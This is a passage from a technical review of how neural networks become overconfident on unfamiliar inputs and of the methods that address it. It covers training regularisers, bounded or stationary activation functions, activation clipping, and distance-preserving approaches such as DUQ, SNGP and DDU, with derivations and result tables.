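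The second term is the penalty that Lee and colleagues applied to outliers, but here it applies to familiar examples. The paper therefore describes label smoothing as outlier exposure that treats familiar examples as the outliers. Label smoothing lowers confidence on the inputs where it should be high.

How much label smoothing harms the detection of unfamiliar inputs depends on the score used to flag them. *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bahri, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reports that a detector based on the nearest training examples in feature space works better after label smoothing, and supports this with theory and experiments. Smoothing may therefore make softmax confidence less useful for detection while making distances between features more useful.

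Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog has targets of 70% and 30%. In *On Mixup Training* (2019), networks trained this way were noticeably less confident on unseen classes and on random noise than ordinary networks. However, *RegMixup* (2022) reports that mixup made networks worse at separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs, reducing AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons. For one CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, AUROC fell from 0.960 to 0.875. RegMixup, which uses mixup as a regulariser, reached 0.967 in the same test and improved on ordinary training in all 12 comparisons.

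*Mixture Outlier Exposure* (2021) found that mixup without outliers helped detect unfamiliar inputs that differed from the training classes only in fine details, but rarely helped with more obviously different ones. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) reports that a form of mixup that blends features, and can blend more than two examples, gives better detection than earlier forms.

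The largest of these studies, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), suggests that the training technique and the warning score have to suit each other. It applied 21 post-hoc methods to 56 networks with the same architecture and training data but different training procedures. Strong regularisation, including mixup and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, narrowed the range of the highest class scores and increased the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Among networks at least as accurate as the standard one, detection declined only slightly on average as accuracy rose, but it declined much more for some methods than others, and ReAct, which clips unusually large activations, was among the worst affected. Methods based on feature distances or statistics were generally more stable.

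## The case for changing the hidden activation functions

Changing the training loss leaves the ReLU units in place, so Hein and colleagues' theorem still applies to the trained network. Some researchers therefore want to replace these units, whose output has no upper limit. If every hidden unit had a maximum output, the gaps between class scores would also have a maximum, and the softmax confidence would stay below some limit short of 100%.

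Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, proved the link between large activations and certainty for any network with a linear output layer. If its confidence tends to 1 as the input grows, at least one activation in the last hidden layer must grow without limit. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that no activation $z_j$ in that layer is larger in size than $B$. With output weights $w_{kj}$ and constants $b_k$, the gap between two class scores is then

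$$f_k-f_l\;\le\;B\sum_j\lvert w_{kj}-w_{lj}\rvert+\lvert b_k-b_l\rvert .$$

With ten classes, confidence can't exceed 69.1% if the largest gap between logits is 3, but it can reach 99.96% if the gap is 10. Bounded units therefore rule out complete certainty, but they keep confidence low only if the output weights are small, and training with cross-entropy tends to enlarge them. GELU doesn't help, because its output, like ReLU's, has no upper limit.

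### Radial basis units

The oldest candidate goes further than a limit, since its output vanishes away from the data. A radial basis unit has a centre, and its output depends only on how far the input is from that centre. It is 1 at the centre and falls towards zero in every direction. Hein and colleagues studied a network with one unit centred on each of the $N$ training examples $x_l$, and class scores

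$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{N}\alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}.$$

The weights $\alpha_{kl}$ come from training, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly a unit's output fades. Let $r$ be the distance from the input $x$ to the nearest training example. Let $A$ be the largest value, over all pairs of classes $k$ and $m$, of the sum $\sum_l\lvert\alpha_{ml}-\alpha_{kl}\rvert$. Their Theorem 3.2 states that every class probability lies within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ if

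$$r^2\ge\frac1\gamma\log\!\left(\frac{A}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}\right).$$

The proof takes three steps. Every training example is at least $r$ away, so every unit's output is at most $e^{-\gamma r^2}$, and no two class scores can differ by more than $A\,e^{-\gamma r^2}$. The condition on $r$ makes this at most $\log(1+K\varepsilon)$. Now write the softmax as

$$p_k=\frac{1}{\sum_{m=1}^{K}e^{f_m-f_k}}.$$

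Each of the $K$ terms in the sum lies between $1/(1+K\varepsilon)$ and $1+K\varepsilon$. The probability is therefore at most $(1+K\varepsilon)/K=1/K+\varepsilon$ and at least $1/\big(K(1+K\varepsilon)\big)$, which is never less than $1/K-\varepsilon$.

For ten classes, $\gamma=1$ and $A=100$, the confidence is at most 11% for any input more than 2.64 away from all the training examples. If training made the weights a hundred times larger, that distance would grow only to 3.40, because $A$ appears inside a logarithm. The guarantee therefore still holds at a similar distance when cross-entropy makes the weights grow. Unlike the limit for radial softmax, it also holds in every direction, so every input far from the training examples gets nearly equal class probabilities, even one in an empty space between two classes.

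The theorem doesn't guarantee that new inputs of a familiar kind are close enough to get a confident answer. Distance is measured between pixel values, and a handwritten 7 moved two pixels to the left can differ from every training image in hundreds of pixels. A large $\gamma$ gives low confidence on horses but may also give low confidence on unusual handwriting. With a small $\gamma$, the guarantee of low confidence starts much farther away. At $\gamma=0.01$, the distance in the example rises from 2.64 to 26.4.

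Deep networks solve this problem by learning features in which two versions of a 7 lie close together, but radial units are awkward to stack. The theorem's network would need 50,000 units for CIFAR-10, one for each training image. Stacked radial units are also hard to train, because training adjusts weights in proportion to the units' slopes, and a radial unit is almost flat far from its centre. At $\gamma=1$, the slope's magnitude is 0.74 at distance 1 and 0.0007 at distance 3. The slopes of successive layers multiply, so two layers at distance 3 would reduce the training signal to less than a millionth of its original size.

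Hein and colleagues described finding a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem. The Bayesian extension with infinitely many ReLU units later provided one. Other researchers use radial functions only in the output layer of a deep network.

### The tent activation

Rozsa and Boult (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, wanted a unit that fades like a radial one but is as cheap to compute as a ReLU. They describe radial and cosine activations as expensive, difficult to train and often less effective than ReLU. Their tent activation is

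$$f(x;\delta)=\max(0,\;\delta-\lvert x\rvert).$$

The output peaks at $\delta$ when the unit's input is zero, falls linearly on both sides, and stays at zero once the input is more than $\delta$ from zero. With $\delta=0.5$, an input of 0.2 or −0.2 gives 0.3, and an input of 3 gives 0, whereas a ReLU would give 3.

The network learns $\delta$ along with its weights. If the tents are too narrow at the start, most inputs fall outside them, where the slope is zero and the network can't learn from them. Rozsa and Boult therefore started with $\delta=1$ and normalised the inputs to every tent to keep them in a similar range throughout training. They also kept $\delta$ between 0.05 and 1 and added a penalty on it, which gradually narrows the tents.

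To argue for the tent, Rozsa and Boult treat each hidden unit as a small classifier that recognises something when its output is positive. They define open space as everything beyond a chosen distance from the training examples, and a unit's open space risk as its total response there divided by its total response in a ball around the known data. A ReLU keeps responding however large its input becomes, so its total response in open space is infinite. They proved that the same holds for any activation that never decreases and is positive for positive inputs, including the sigmoid and tanh. The total area under a tent is $\delta^2$, so its risk is finite.

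This argument concerns the single number a unit receives, and a bounded risk there doesn't carry over directly to images. A tent unit with weights $w$ and constant $b$ responds wherever $\lvert\langle w,x\rangle+b\rvert<\delta$, which in the space of images is a slab, thin in one direction and endless in all the others. Some inputs arbitrarily far away therefore still activate a tent unit, whereas a radial unit responds only near one point.

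### What the tent experiments measured

Rozsa and Boult tested resistance to adversarial attacks, which alter an image so that the classifier mislabels it. The table gives accuracy on altered MNIST digits when the attacker has full access to the network. The middle column gives results for adversarial training, in which an ordinary network is trained on altered images.

| Attack | ReLU network | Adversarial training | Tent network |
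|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 11.8% | 96.1% | 87.6% |
| Basic iterative | 0.4% | 91.5% | 88.4% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.4% | 91.5% | 88.4% |
| DeepFool | 7.5% | 2.1% | 92.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner, total change | 5.8% | 85.2% | 95.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, largest change | 40.0% | 94.6% | 97.8% |
| Average | 11.0% | 76.8% | 91.8% |

The lead of 15 percentage points comes from DeepFool alone. Without that row, the averages are 91.6% for tents and 91.8% for adversarial training.

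DeepFool also had no limit on how much it could change an image. With enough change, any picture of a 7 can become a picture of a 1, so an unlimited attack should nearly always succeed. The tent network's 92.9% therefore suggests that the search usually got stuck. Such a failure is likely, because these attacks follow the slope of the network's output, and a tent has no slope outside its width.

Another of Rozsa and Boult's results supports this. They made altered images using an ordinary network and tested the tent network on them. Its accuracy under the fast gradient sign attack was 73.9%, compared with 87.6% when the attacker had full access to it. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so the direct attack must have missed changes that would have worked. The adversarially trained network was, as expected, more accurate on the transferred images (97.9%) than under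 direct attack (96.1%).

Without the penalty on its width, the tent shape also did little, and accuracy under attack averaged 30.6%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the six attacks averaged 73.5% with tents and 41.8% with adversarial training. However, tents reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs to 85.3%, from 95.6% with ReLUs.

All of these numbers come from tests on familiar images with small changes. Rozsa and Boult wanted the network to classify altered digits correctly, not to detect unknown inputs, so their results don't show how confident a digit classifier with tent activations would be when given a picture of a horse.

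### Why tent and tanh networks settle far from the data

The method used to prove Hein and colleagues' theorem also shows how bounded units behave far from the data. The argument below is an inference from the formulas and does not appear in any of the papers. Suppose a network has ordinary layers and no skip connections, and its input moves outwards along the ray $\alpha x$ as $\alpha$ grows.

Each unit in the first hidden layer receives $\alpha\langle w,x\rangle+b$. On almost every ray, all of these inputs grow without limit in the positive or negative direction, like the class scores under radial softmax.

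If the units are tents, they all output exactly zero beyond some distance in almost every direction. The later layers then receive the same zeros for all these distant inputs, so the class scores are also the same and depend only on the later layers' weights and constants.

The tanh function rises from −1 to 1, so as an input $x$ moves outward along a ray from the origin, each tanh unit in the first layer approaches −1 or 1, depending on the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$. That layer's output therefore approaches a fixed pattern of plus and minus ones, and the outputs of later layers approach constants. Different rays can give different patterns, so the confidence can differ between rays.

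Suppose a two-class network has two tanh units, with inputs $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the gap between its class scores is $1.5\tanh(u_1)+0.5\tanh(u_2)$.

| Sign of $u_1$ | Sign of $u_2$ | Gap far away | Class 1's probability far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 2 | 88.1% |
| + | − | 1 | 73.1% |
| − | + | −1 | 26.9% |
| − | − | −2 | 11.9% |

As the input moves farther away, the confidence settles at 88.1% or 73.1%, without reaching 100% or falling to 50%. Multiplying both output weights by five would change these values to 99.995% and 99.3%. A tent network's single answer for far-away inputs can be just as confident, because the loss depends only on the training examples, which don't normally switch off every unit in the first layer. Vagel's radial softmax had the same weakness.

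### A test with tanh

Grefsrud and colleagues, who found that ReLU ensembles and dropout had almost no uncertainty far from the data, repeated their experiment with tanh. They drew each point's distance from the centre from a gamma distribution, which is skewed with a long tail, and chose its angle at random. The average distance was 10 for class 1 and 18 for class 2 in one dataset, and 6 and 12 in the other. Because they knew how the points were generated, they could calculate the exact class probability at every point and compare the networks' estimates with it. The classes overlap so much that even a classifier using the exact probabilities would be right only about 74% of the time.

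They trained on between 250 and 10,000 points. Each network had three hidden layers of 200 units, and each ensemble had 20 networks. Besides ordinary ensembles and dropout, they tested two other neural methods. A conflictual ensemble biases its members towards different classes so that they disagree where data are scarce. Evidential deep learning trains one network to output a distribution over the class probabilities. Their remaining two methods, a Gaussian process and a mixture model of the data, have no hidden activation functions to change.

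With ReLU, most of the estimated probabilities far from the data were about 1. With tanh, they levelled off at around 0.8 and stayed there out to a distance of 1,000. This fits the argument above, which implies a constant below 1 but doesn't determine its value.

The uncertainty was no longer zero, but it was inconsistent. On the dataset with averages of 6 and 12, it rose strongly with distance for both kinds of ensemble when they were trained on at least 1,000 points. On the other dataset, it did not clearly rise for the ensembles or dropout. It rose for evidential deep learning, but the estimates varied so much with direction that Grefsrud and colleagues considered them unreliable in practice. They concluded that tanh was not a robust solution. The Gaussian process gave probabilities of about 0.5 far from the data on both datasets.

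Kolmogorov–Arnold networks learn the shape of each activation function from the data, usually as a spline, a curve built from polynomial pieces over a limited interval. The training data don't determine the curve beyond their own range, so its behavior there depends on how the designer extends it. If the designer sets the spline to zero outside its interval, the network's output should stop changing far from the data, as it does with tent activations, but extending the spline in a straight line brings back the unlimited growth.

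### Activations that imitate a Gaussian process

Other researchers have tried to make a neural network behave like a Gaussian process by choosing its activations. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its covariance function, or kernel, $\kappa(x,x')$ describes how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. A kernel is stationary if it depends only on the difference $x-x'$. With the usual stationary kernels, the relation fades with distance, so the training data have almost no influence on the prediction at an input far from them. That prediction returns to the starting assumption, which in a two-class problem is a score with mean zero and a wide spread.

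A network with one hidden layer and random weights becomes a Gaussian process as the layer becomes infinitely wide. With the activation function $\sigma$ and starting distributions $p(w)$ and $p(b)$ for the weights and constants, its kernel is

$$\kappa(x,x')=\int p(w)\,p(b)\;\sigma(w^\top x+b)\;\sigma(w^\top x'+b)\;dw\,db.$$

ReLU gives a kernel that is not stationary. Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020), in *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, worked backwards from a kernel they wanted to the activation that produces it. They chose the Matérn family, a popular set of stationary kernels in which a parameter $\nu$ sets how smooth the functions are. They split the kernel into its frequencies, found a filter that would turn random noise into functions with those frequencies, and used the filter's response to a single pulse as the activation. Apart from a constant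 factor, the result is

$$\sigma(x)=x^{\nu-1/2}\,e^{-\lambda x}\ \text{ for } x>0,\qquad \sigma(x)=0\ \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $\lambda=\sqrt{2\nu}/\ell$ and $\ell$ is a length scale. With $\nu=3/2$ and $\ell=1$, the output rises from zero, peaks at an input of 0.58 and then fades away. As $\nu$ grows, the curve approaches the bell shape of a radial basis function.

Changing the activation isn't enough to get a Gaussian process's uncertainty, because the link between the two holds for a distribution of weights, and a single trained network has only one set. Far from the training data, that network's Matérn units switch off and its scores settle at constants, as in a tent network. The engineer also has to average over many plausible sets of weights, which Meronen and colleagues did with Monte Carlo dropout. They guarantee the link only for a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer.

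They trained a network on five CIFAR-10 classes (planes, cars, birds, cats and deer) and tested it on all ten. The network was a pretrained GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, with one extra layer before the output. Only the extra layer's activation differed between versions. ReLU and Matérn with $\nu=5/2$ were both 97% accurate. The spread of the predictions across dropout runs separated familiar from unfamiliar classes with Matérn units, more clearly at smaller values of $\nu$, but not at all with ReLU. On the known classes, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class (lower is better) was 0.11 with Matérn units and 0.18 with ReLU.

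In a second test, the network had to identify 100 simulated radar transmitters. Accuracy was again nearly the same, at 59.3% and 59.5%, and Matérn units better separated unknown transmitters from known ones, even when the two were very similar. These comparisons isolate the effect of the activation well, but they tested it in only one layer, applied to features that other layers had computed.

Matérn units share some of radial units' training problems because they output almost zero for most inputs. Meronen and colleagues report that a suitable learning rate was usually enough to train them, and that they had trouble only with the least smooth version, whose output jumps where the input is zero.

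### Periodic activations

The Matérn activation makes a network only locally stationary. The network's kernel is the stationary one multiplied by a bell-shaped factor for each input, centred on the origin. In one dimension, with $\ell=1$ and a variance of 1 for the constants $b$, the variance of the score at distance 3 is 5% of its value at the origin, and at distance 6 it is less than 0.001%. Far enough out, all the plausible networks give a score close to zero. The averaged prediction in a two-class problem is then close to 50%, as it should be, but a warning based on disagreement between the networks fails because their scores are nearly identical.

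Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021), in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity*, removed the bell-shaped factor by using units that never fade. Take $\sigma(x)=\sqrt2\sin(x)$, with the constant $b$ equally likely to be anywhere between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The kernel then contains the product

$$2\sin(wx+b)\sin(wx'+b)=\cos\big(w(x-x')\big)-\cos\big(w(x+x')+2b\big).$$

The last term averages to zero over $b$, which leaves

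$$\kappa(x,x')=\int p(w)\cos\big(w(x-x')\big)\,dw.$$

The kernel depends only on the difference between the inputs, so it is stationary everywhere. When $x=x'$ the cosine is 1, so the variance is the same at every distance from the origin. The distribution of the weights determines the kernel. If the weights follow a normal distribution with variance 1, the correlation between the outputs at two inputs a distance $d$ apart is $e^{-d^2/2}$, or about 0.01 at a distance of 3. A Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails, gives the Matérn family. A triangle wave and a periodic version of ReLU also give these kernels, but only approximately.

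Averaging over weights matters even more for sine networks. Along a ray, a single sine network's activations keep rising and falling forever, so its confidence generally does too, and a distant input may fall on a peak. The waves cancel out only when we average over many plausible networks.

The researchers replaced the activation function in the last hidden layer of CIFAR-10 classifiers and approximated the distribution of plausible weights with a Gaussian. They compared ReLU, Matérn and sine units on pictures from CIFAR-100 and pictures of house numbers from SVHN, using two measures of uncertainty.

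The entropy of the averaged prediction separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures to some extent in all the networks, including the one with ReLUs. It was higher for the house numbers than for CIFAR-100, which looks more like the training data. The variance of the predicted probabilities differed more between activations. In the ReLU network it was lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-100, and in the locally stationary Matérn network it was low on every dataset. Meronen and colleagues prefer variance for detecting unfamiliar pictures because entropy can also be high for a familiar picture that falls between two classes. An engineer who uses entropy has less reason to change the activation, since the ReLU network already gave a useful ranking by that measure.

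On MNIST digits that the researchers rotated after training, the ReLU network remained overconfident as its accuracy fell. Networks with stationary activations were about as accurate but less confident.

Periodic units were harder to train and needed a relatively large hidden layer, because the fast approximations often estimated the uncertainty about the constants $b$ poorly. A more accurate but slower sampling method worked with 30 hidden units on a small two-dimensional dataset. The last-layer Bayesian methods for ReLU networks avoid retraining the network.

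### Clipping and scaling the activations of a trained network

An engineer can also limit a network's activations after training. Unfamiliar inputs often produce a few unusually large activations. ReAct, a method by Sun and colleagues, therefore replaces each activation $z_j$ in the last hidden layer with $\min(z_j,c)$, where $c$ is a fixed limit, and computes the warning score from the clipped feature. With $c=1$, the feature (0.4, 0.8, 6) becomes (0.4, 0.8, 1), which reduces the third unit's effect on the scores.

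The theorem by Azizmalayeri and colleagues implies that clipping every feature this way also rules out complete certainty. A clipped ReLU feature lies between 0 and $c$, so the class scores are bounded. The energy score therefore levels off too, whereas in an ordinary ReLU network it makes inputs look more familiar the more distant they are. As with tanh, the value it approaches depends on the direction and isn't guaranteed to identify the input as unfamiliar.

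Activation shaping (ASH) and SCALE also modify the activations before computing the energy. *Catalyst*, by Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), instead uses information that most image networks discard just before the output layer. Each channel of the last convolutional layer is a small grid of activations, one for each part of the image, and the network keeps only the grid's average. A grid with the values 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a grid with the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 both have an average of 1, but their maxima are 1 and 4.

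Catalyst takes the average, standard deviation or maximum of each channel and caps it at a value $c$, so that a few extreme channels can't dominate. It adds up the capped values and multiplies the usual score by the total. This better separates familiar from unfamiliar images if familiar images tend to have larger totals. The table gives the average FPR@95 over six unfamiliar datasets for the CIFAR networks and four for ImageNet, with Catalyst using the channel maximum.

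| Warning score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 58.3% | 79.9% | 64.8% |
| Energy | 35.5% | 70.2% | 57.5% |
| Energy with ReAct | 29.8% | 57.8% | 30.8% |
| ASH | 21.0% | 49.5% | 22.8% |
| SCALE | 21.1% | 48.1% | 21.9% |
| Energy with Catalyst | 16.6% | 46.0% | 29.9% |
| Energy with ReAct and Catalyst | 13.2% | 34.7% | 17.6% |

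Clipping alone nearly halved the error of the energy score on ImageNet but had a smaller effect on the CIFAR datasets. Hassan and colleagues report that Catalyst cuts the average FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 by 32.87%. This reduction is relative to the best earlier result, 19.7%, and equals 6.5 percentage points. When the familiar images were from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-100, the gain over SCALE was marginal. They think this is because the network's features for the two datasets are so similar, and rescaling those features is unlikely to solve that problem.

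These edits help with detection, but the results don't show whether they lower the reported confidence.

### The information in a large activation

Azizmalayeri and colleagues object that ReAct may throw away useful information. An extreme activation leads to false certainty, but it is also evidence that the input is unusual. They therefore leave the activations alone and measure how far they exceed a threshold $\tau$:

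$$g(x)=\big\lVert\max(z-\tau,\,0)\big\rVert_2 .$$

Here $z$ is the feature, and the double bars denote vector length. For tabular data, they set $\tau$ to 1.1 times the 99.9th percentile of activations on familiar validation data, so $g$ is close to zero for familiar inputs. They multiply $g$ by a constant and add the result to an existing warning score, which is higher for less familiar inputs.

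Their theorem explains why this works far from the data. Wherever the confidence of a ReLU network tends to 1, some activation grows without limit, and so does $g$. A warning score based on softmax confidence can change only by a limited amount, so the added term eventually outweighs it and raises the combined score.

To test this, they created unfamiliar inputs by taking familiar records from five tabular datasets, including patient data, and multiplying one variable by a factor of between 2 and 1,000. Adding $g$, which didn't require retraining the network or collecting outliers, improved the AUROC of softmax confidence by an average of 45.6%. In a more realistic test, they used records from one intensive-care database as unfamiliar inputs for a network trained on another, and reported an average improvement of 41.1%.

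Bounded activations may not be a complete repair, because they can remove the differences between distant inputs. Once every first-layer unit in a tanh network has saturated, an input at distance 1,000 and one at distance 1,000,000 produce almost identical activations in every layer, so no warning score computed from those activations can distinguish them. A tent network gives nearly all distant inputs the same activations. An engineer could still recognise that pattern, but only by checking the hidden layers, because the softmax may assign high confidence to those inputs. Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the extra term also misses some unfamiliar inputs, namely those that produce no extreme activations.

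## The case for networks that preserve distance

Some unfamiliar inputs produce no extreme activations, and their features can match those of familiar inputs. When they do, no warning score computed from those features can distinguish the two. Some researchers therefore constrain the hidden layers during training so that inputs that are far apart stay far apart in feature space. An output layer that responds to distance can then be less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

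### Feature collapse

Feature collapse happens when a network gives an unfamiliar input nearly the same feature as a familiar one. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how ordinary training can cause this, using a task with two input values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both usually close to zero. Apart from a little noise, the correct class depends only on the sign of $x_1$, so the most accurate classifier ignores $x_2$.

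Suppose such a classifier has two hidden units, ReLU$(x_1)$ and ReLU$(-x_1)$. The ordinary input (1, 0.5) gives the feature (1, 0), and so does (1, 1000), although no training input has a second value near 1000. Because the features are identical, the softmax confidence, the energy and the distance to the nearest training feature are also identical.

Whether this is a fault depends on what $x_2$ measures. If $x_2$ comes from a patient's blood test, a doctor would want a warning. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. We can't tell which case applies from the training labels, because they are the same in both.

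### Class centres and a gradient penalty

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), replaces the softmax with distances to class centres, or centroids. It multiplies the feature $z$ by a learned matrix $W_c$ for each class $c$ and compares the result with that class's centroid $e_c$, a vector of length $n$:

$$K_c=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\tfrac1n\lVert W_cz-e_c\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

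The predicted class is the one with the largest $K_c$, and that value is the confidence. With a length scale of $\sigma=0.1$, a mean squared difference of 0.002 gives a confidence of 90.5%, and a difference of 0.1 gives 0.7%. Every class can have a low value at once, as with one-versus-rest outputs. The function has the same bell shape as Hein and colleagues' radial units, but it measures distance between learned features instead of pixels.

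Training raises $K_c$ for the correct class and lowers it for the others. Each centroid follows a moving average of its class's transformed features, which made training more stable than in earlier radial networks. None of this prevents collapse, so the researchers added a penalty on the gradient, which describes how quickly the output changes as the input changes:

$$\lambda\left(\Big\lVert\nabla_x\sum_cK_c\Big\rVert^2-1\right)^2.$$

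The penalty discourages outputs that change too fast, which would hurt generalisation, and outputs that hardly change at all. On the two moons dataset, DUQ was certain only on the crescents. When only overly large gradients were penalised, the confident areas extended beyond the data.

The penalty doesn't provably prevent collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that it has no effect in directions at right angles to the gradient. In the two-value example, the gradient could have length 1 even if the network ignored $x_2$.

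DUQ was compared with ensembles, which perform well but multiply the computation by the number of networks. The table shows results for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers.

| Method | AUROC | Training time per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 0.906 | 21 seconds |
| DUQ without the penalty | 0.861 | 27 seconds |
| DUQ with the penalty | 0.927 | 103 seconds |
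| Ensemble of five networks | 0.933 | 105 seconds |

DUQ took about as much computation to train as the ensemble, but it was about four times faster at prediction and only 25% slower than a single softmax network. The penalty lowered DUQ's accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. A softmax network reached 94.1% and an ensemble 95.2%.

In another test, networks trained on pictures of clothing had to recognise handwritten digits as unfamiliar. DUQ had an AUROC of 0.955, against 0.861 for the ensemble. It reached 0.948 without the penalty, so the distance-based output produced most of the gain over the ensemble.

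DUQ has been hard to train on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, probably because of the gradient penalty. Replacing the penalty with spectral normalisation, which the next method uses, made training possible, but results still varied widely between runs.

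### Bounding each residual layer

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, who are not the group behind the energy score, began with the question of what a classifier should ideally predict. Suppose it knows the probability $\pi(x)$ that an input is familiar, but nothing about how labels behave on unfamiliar inputs. They proved that the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss is

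$$p_k(x)=\pi(x)\,p_k^{\text{in}}(x)+\frac{1-\pi(x)}{K},$$

where $p_k^{\text{in}}$ is the prediction learned from familiar data. If a digit classifier is 99% sure of a 7 but the image has only a 20% chance of being familiar, the best probability for the 7 is 27.8%. The classifier therefore needs some estimate of $\pi(x)$, and Liu and colleagues base theirs on distance from the training data.

Their method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), uses the structure of residual networks. A residual layer adds a correction to its own input, $h(x)=x+g(x)$. Suppose that $g$ never changes by more than $\alpha$ times the change in its input, with $\alpha$ below 1. The correction can then cancel only part of the difference between two inputs, or add to it by the same amount at most:

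$$(1-\alpha)\lVert x-x'\rVert\;\le\;\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\;\le\;(1+\alpha)\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Over $m$ such layers, the factors become $(1-\alpha)^m$ and $(1+\alpha)^m$. The lower bound rules out feature collapse, because two different inputs can't map to the same feature. The upper bound keeps a new input's feature close to the training features if the input is close to the training data.

The bounds weaken quickly with depth. The table gives their values for 12 residual layers, the number in Liu and colleagues' tests on points in the plane. The last column is the upper bound divided by the lower one. This ratio is how many times farther from the training data an unfamiliar input must be than a familiar one before the bounds guarantee that its feature is also farther from the training features.

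| $\alpha$ | Lower bound | Upper bound | Required ratio of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 130 | 531,441 |

Liu and colleagues limit $\alpha$ with spectral normalisation. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. After each training step, the method estimates this norm and scales the matrix down if the norm exceeds a limit $c$. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so setting $c$ below 1 also keeps $\alpha$ below 1.

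On images, however, Liu and colleagues set $c=6$, because smaller limits hurt the accuracy of convolutional networks. The proof gives no useful lower bound at that setting, so the case for SNGP on images rests on experiments. Liu and colleagues point out that the method controls convolutional layers imprecisely and that other parts of the network can rescale them. They leave open whether some other mechanism preserves the distances.

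### An output layer made of random waves

SNGP's output layer approximates a Gaussian process that receives the features as its input. It first passes the feature $h$ through $D$ cosine units with random weights $W$ and constants $b$ that training never changes:

$$\Phi(h)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos(Wh+b),\qquad f_k=\beta_k^\top\Phi(h).$$

Only the output weights $\beta_k$ are learned. As with the sine units in the previous section, the average product of the waves approximates a function of the distance $d$ between two features, here $e^{-d^2/2}$. The approximation improves as $D$ grows, and Liu and colleagues used 1,024 units for images.

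A Laplace approximation, like the one Kristiadi and colleagues used, then gives each score a variance of $\Phi^\top\Sigma_k\Phi$, with

$$\Sigma_k^{-1}=I+\sum_{i}p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\Phi_i$ belongs to training example $i$ and $p_{ik}$ is its predicted probability for class $k$. Each training example reduces the variance for features similar to its own. For a feature unlike all of them, the variance stays near its starting value of about 1. The scores also can't grow without limit, because a cosine never leaves the range from −1 to 1. For prediction, the method draws ten sets of scores and averages their softmax probabilities. This is cheap because the hidden layers run only once.

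The table shows the main image experiment, with a Wide ResNet (a residual network with many channels per layer) trained on CIFAR-10. Detection is measured by the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Method | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.0% | 0.781 | 0.835 | 3.9 ms |
| Spectral normalisation only | 96.0% | 0.974 | 0.859 | 5.2 ms |
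| Gaussian-process output only | 95.9% | 0.976 | 0.887 | 5.6 ms |
| SNGP | 95.9% | 0.990 | 0.905 | 6.3 ms |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 96.6% | 0.964 | 0.888 | 38.1 ms |

SNGP detected unfamiliar images better than the ensemble in about a sixth of the running time, though it was slightly less accurate. Spectral normalisation or the new output layer alone produced most of the gain on images of house numbers. On CIFAR-100, which is closer to the training data, the output layer contributed more than spectral normalisation. All methods scored unfamiliarity with $K/(K+\sum_k e^{f_k})$, which ranks inputs exactly as the energy score does.

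Liu and colleagues also tested SNGP on requests to a chatbot that offered 150 services. SNGP raised the AUROC for recognising requests outside those services from 0.897 to 0.969. It took 17 ms per sentence, compared with 84 ms for the ensemble. They applied spectral normalisation to only one layer of the language model BERT, because they found that its pretraining already preserved distances well.

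### Gaussians fitted to the features

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether these special output layers are necessary once the features are good enough. Their method, DDU, trains a residual network with spectral normalisation and an ordinary softmax. After training, it calculates the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of each class's features. The density of a new feature $z$ is

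$$q(z)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training examples in class $c$ and $\mathcal N$ is the Gaussian density. A low density marks the input as unfamiliar. Fitting the Gaussians takes one pass through the training data and needs no outliers.

DDU uses density to detect unfamiliar inputs and the softmax to detect ambiguous ones. A sloppy digit that could be a 4 or a 9 is familiar but ambiguous, so its density should be high and its softmax probabilities spread out. A picture of a shoe should have a low density, whatever its softmax probabilities are. DUQ can't separate these cases, because an ambiguous digit lies between two centroids and can be far from both.

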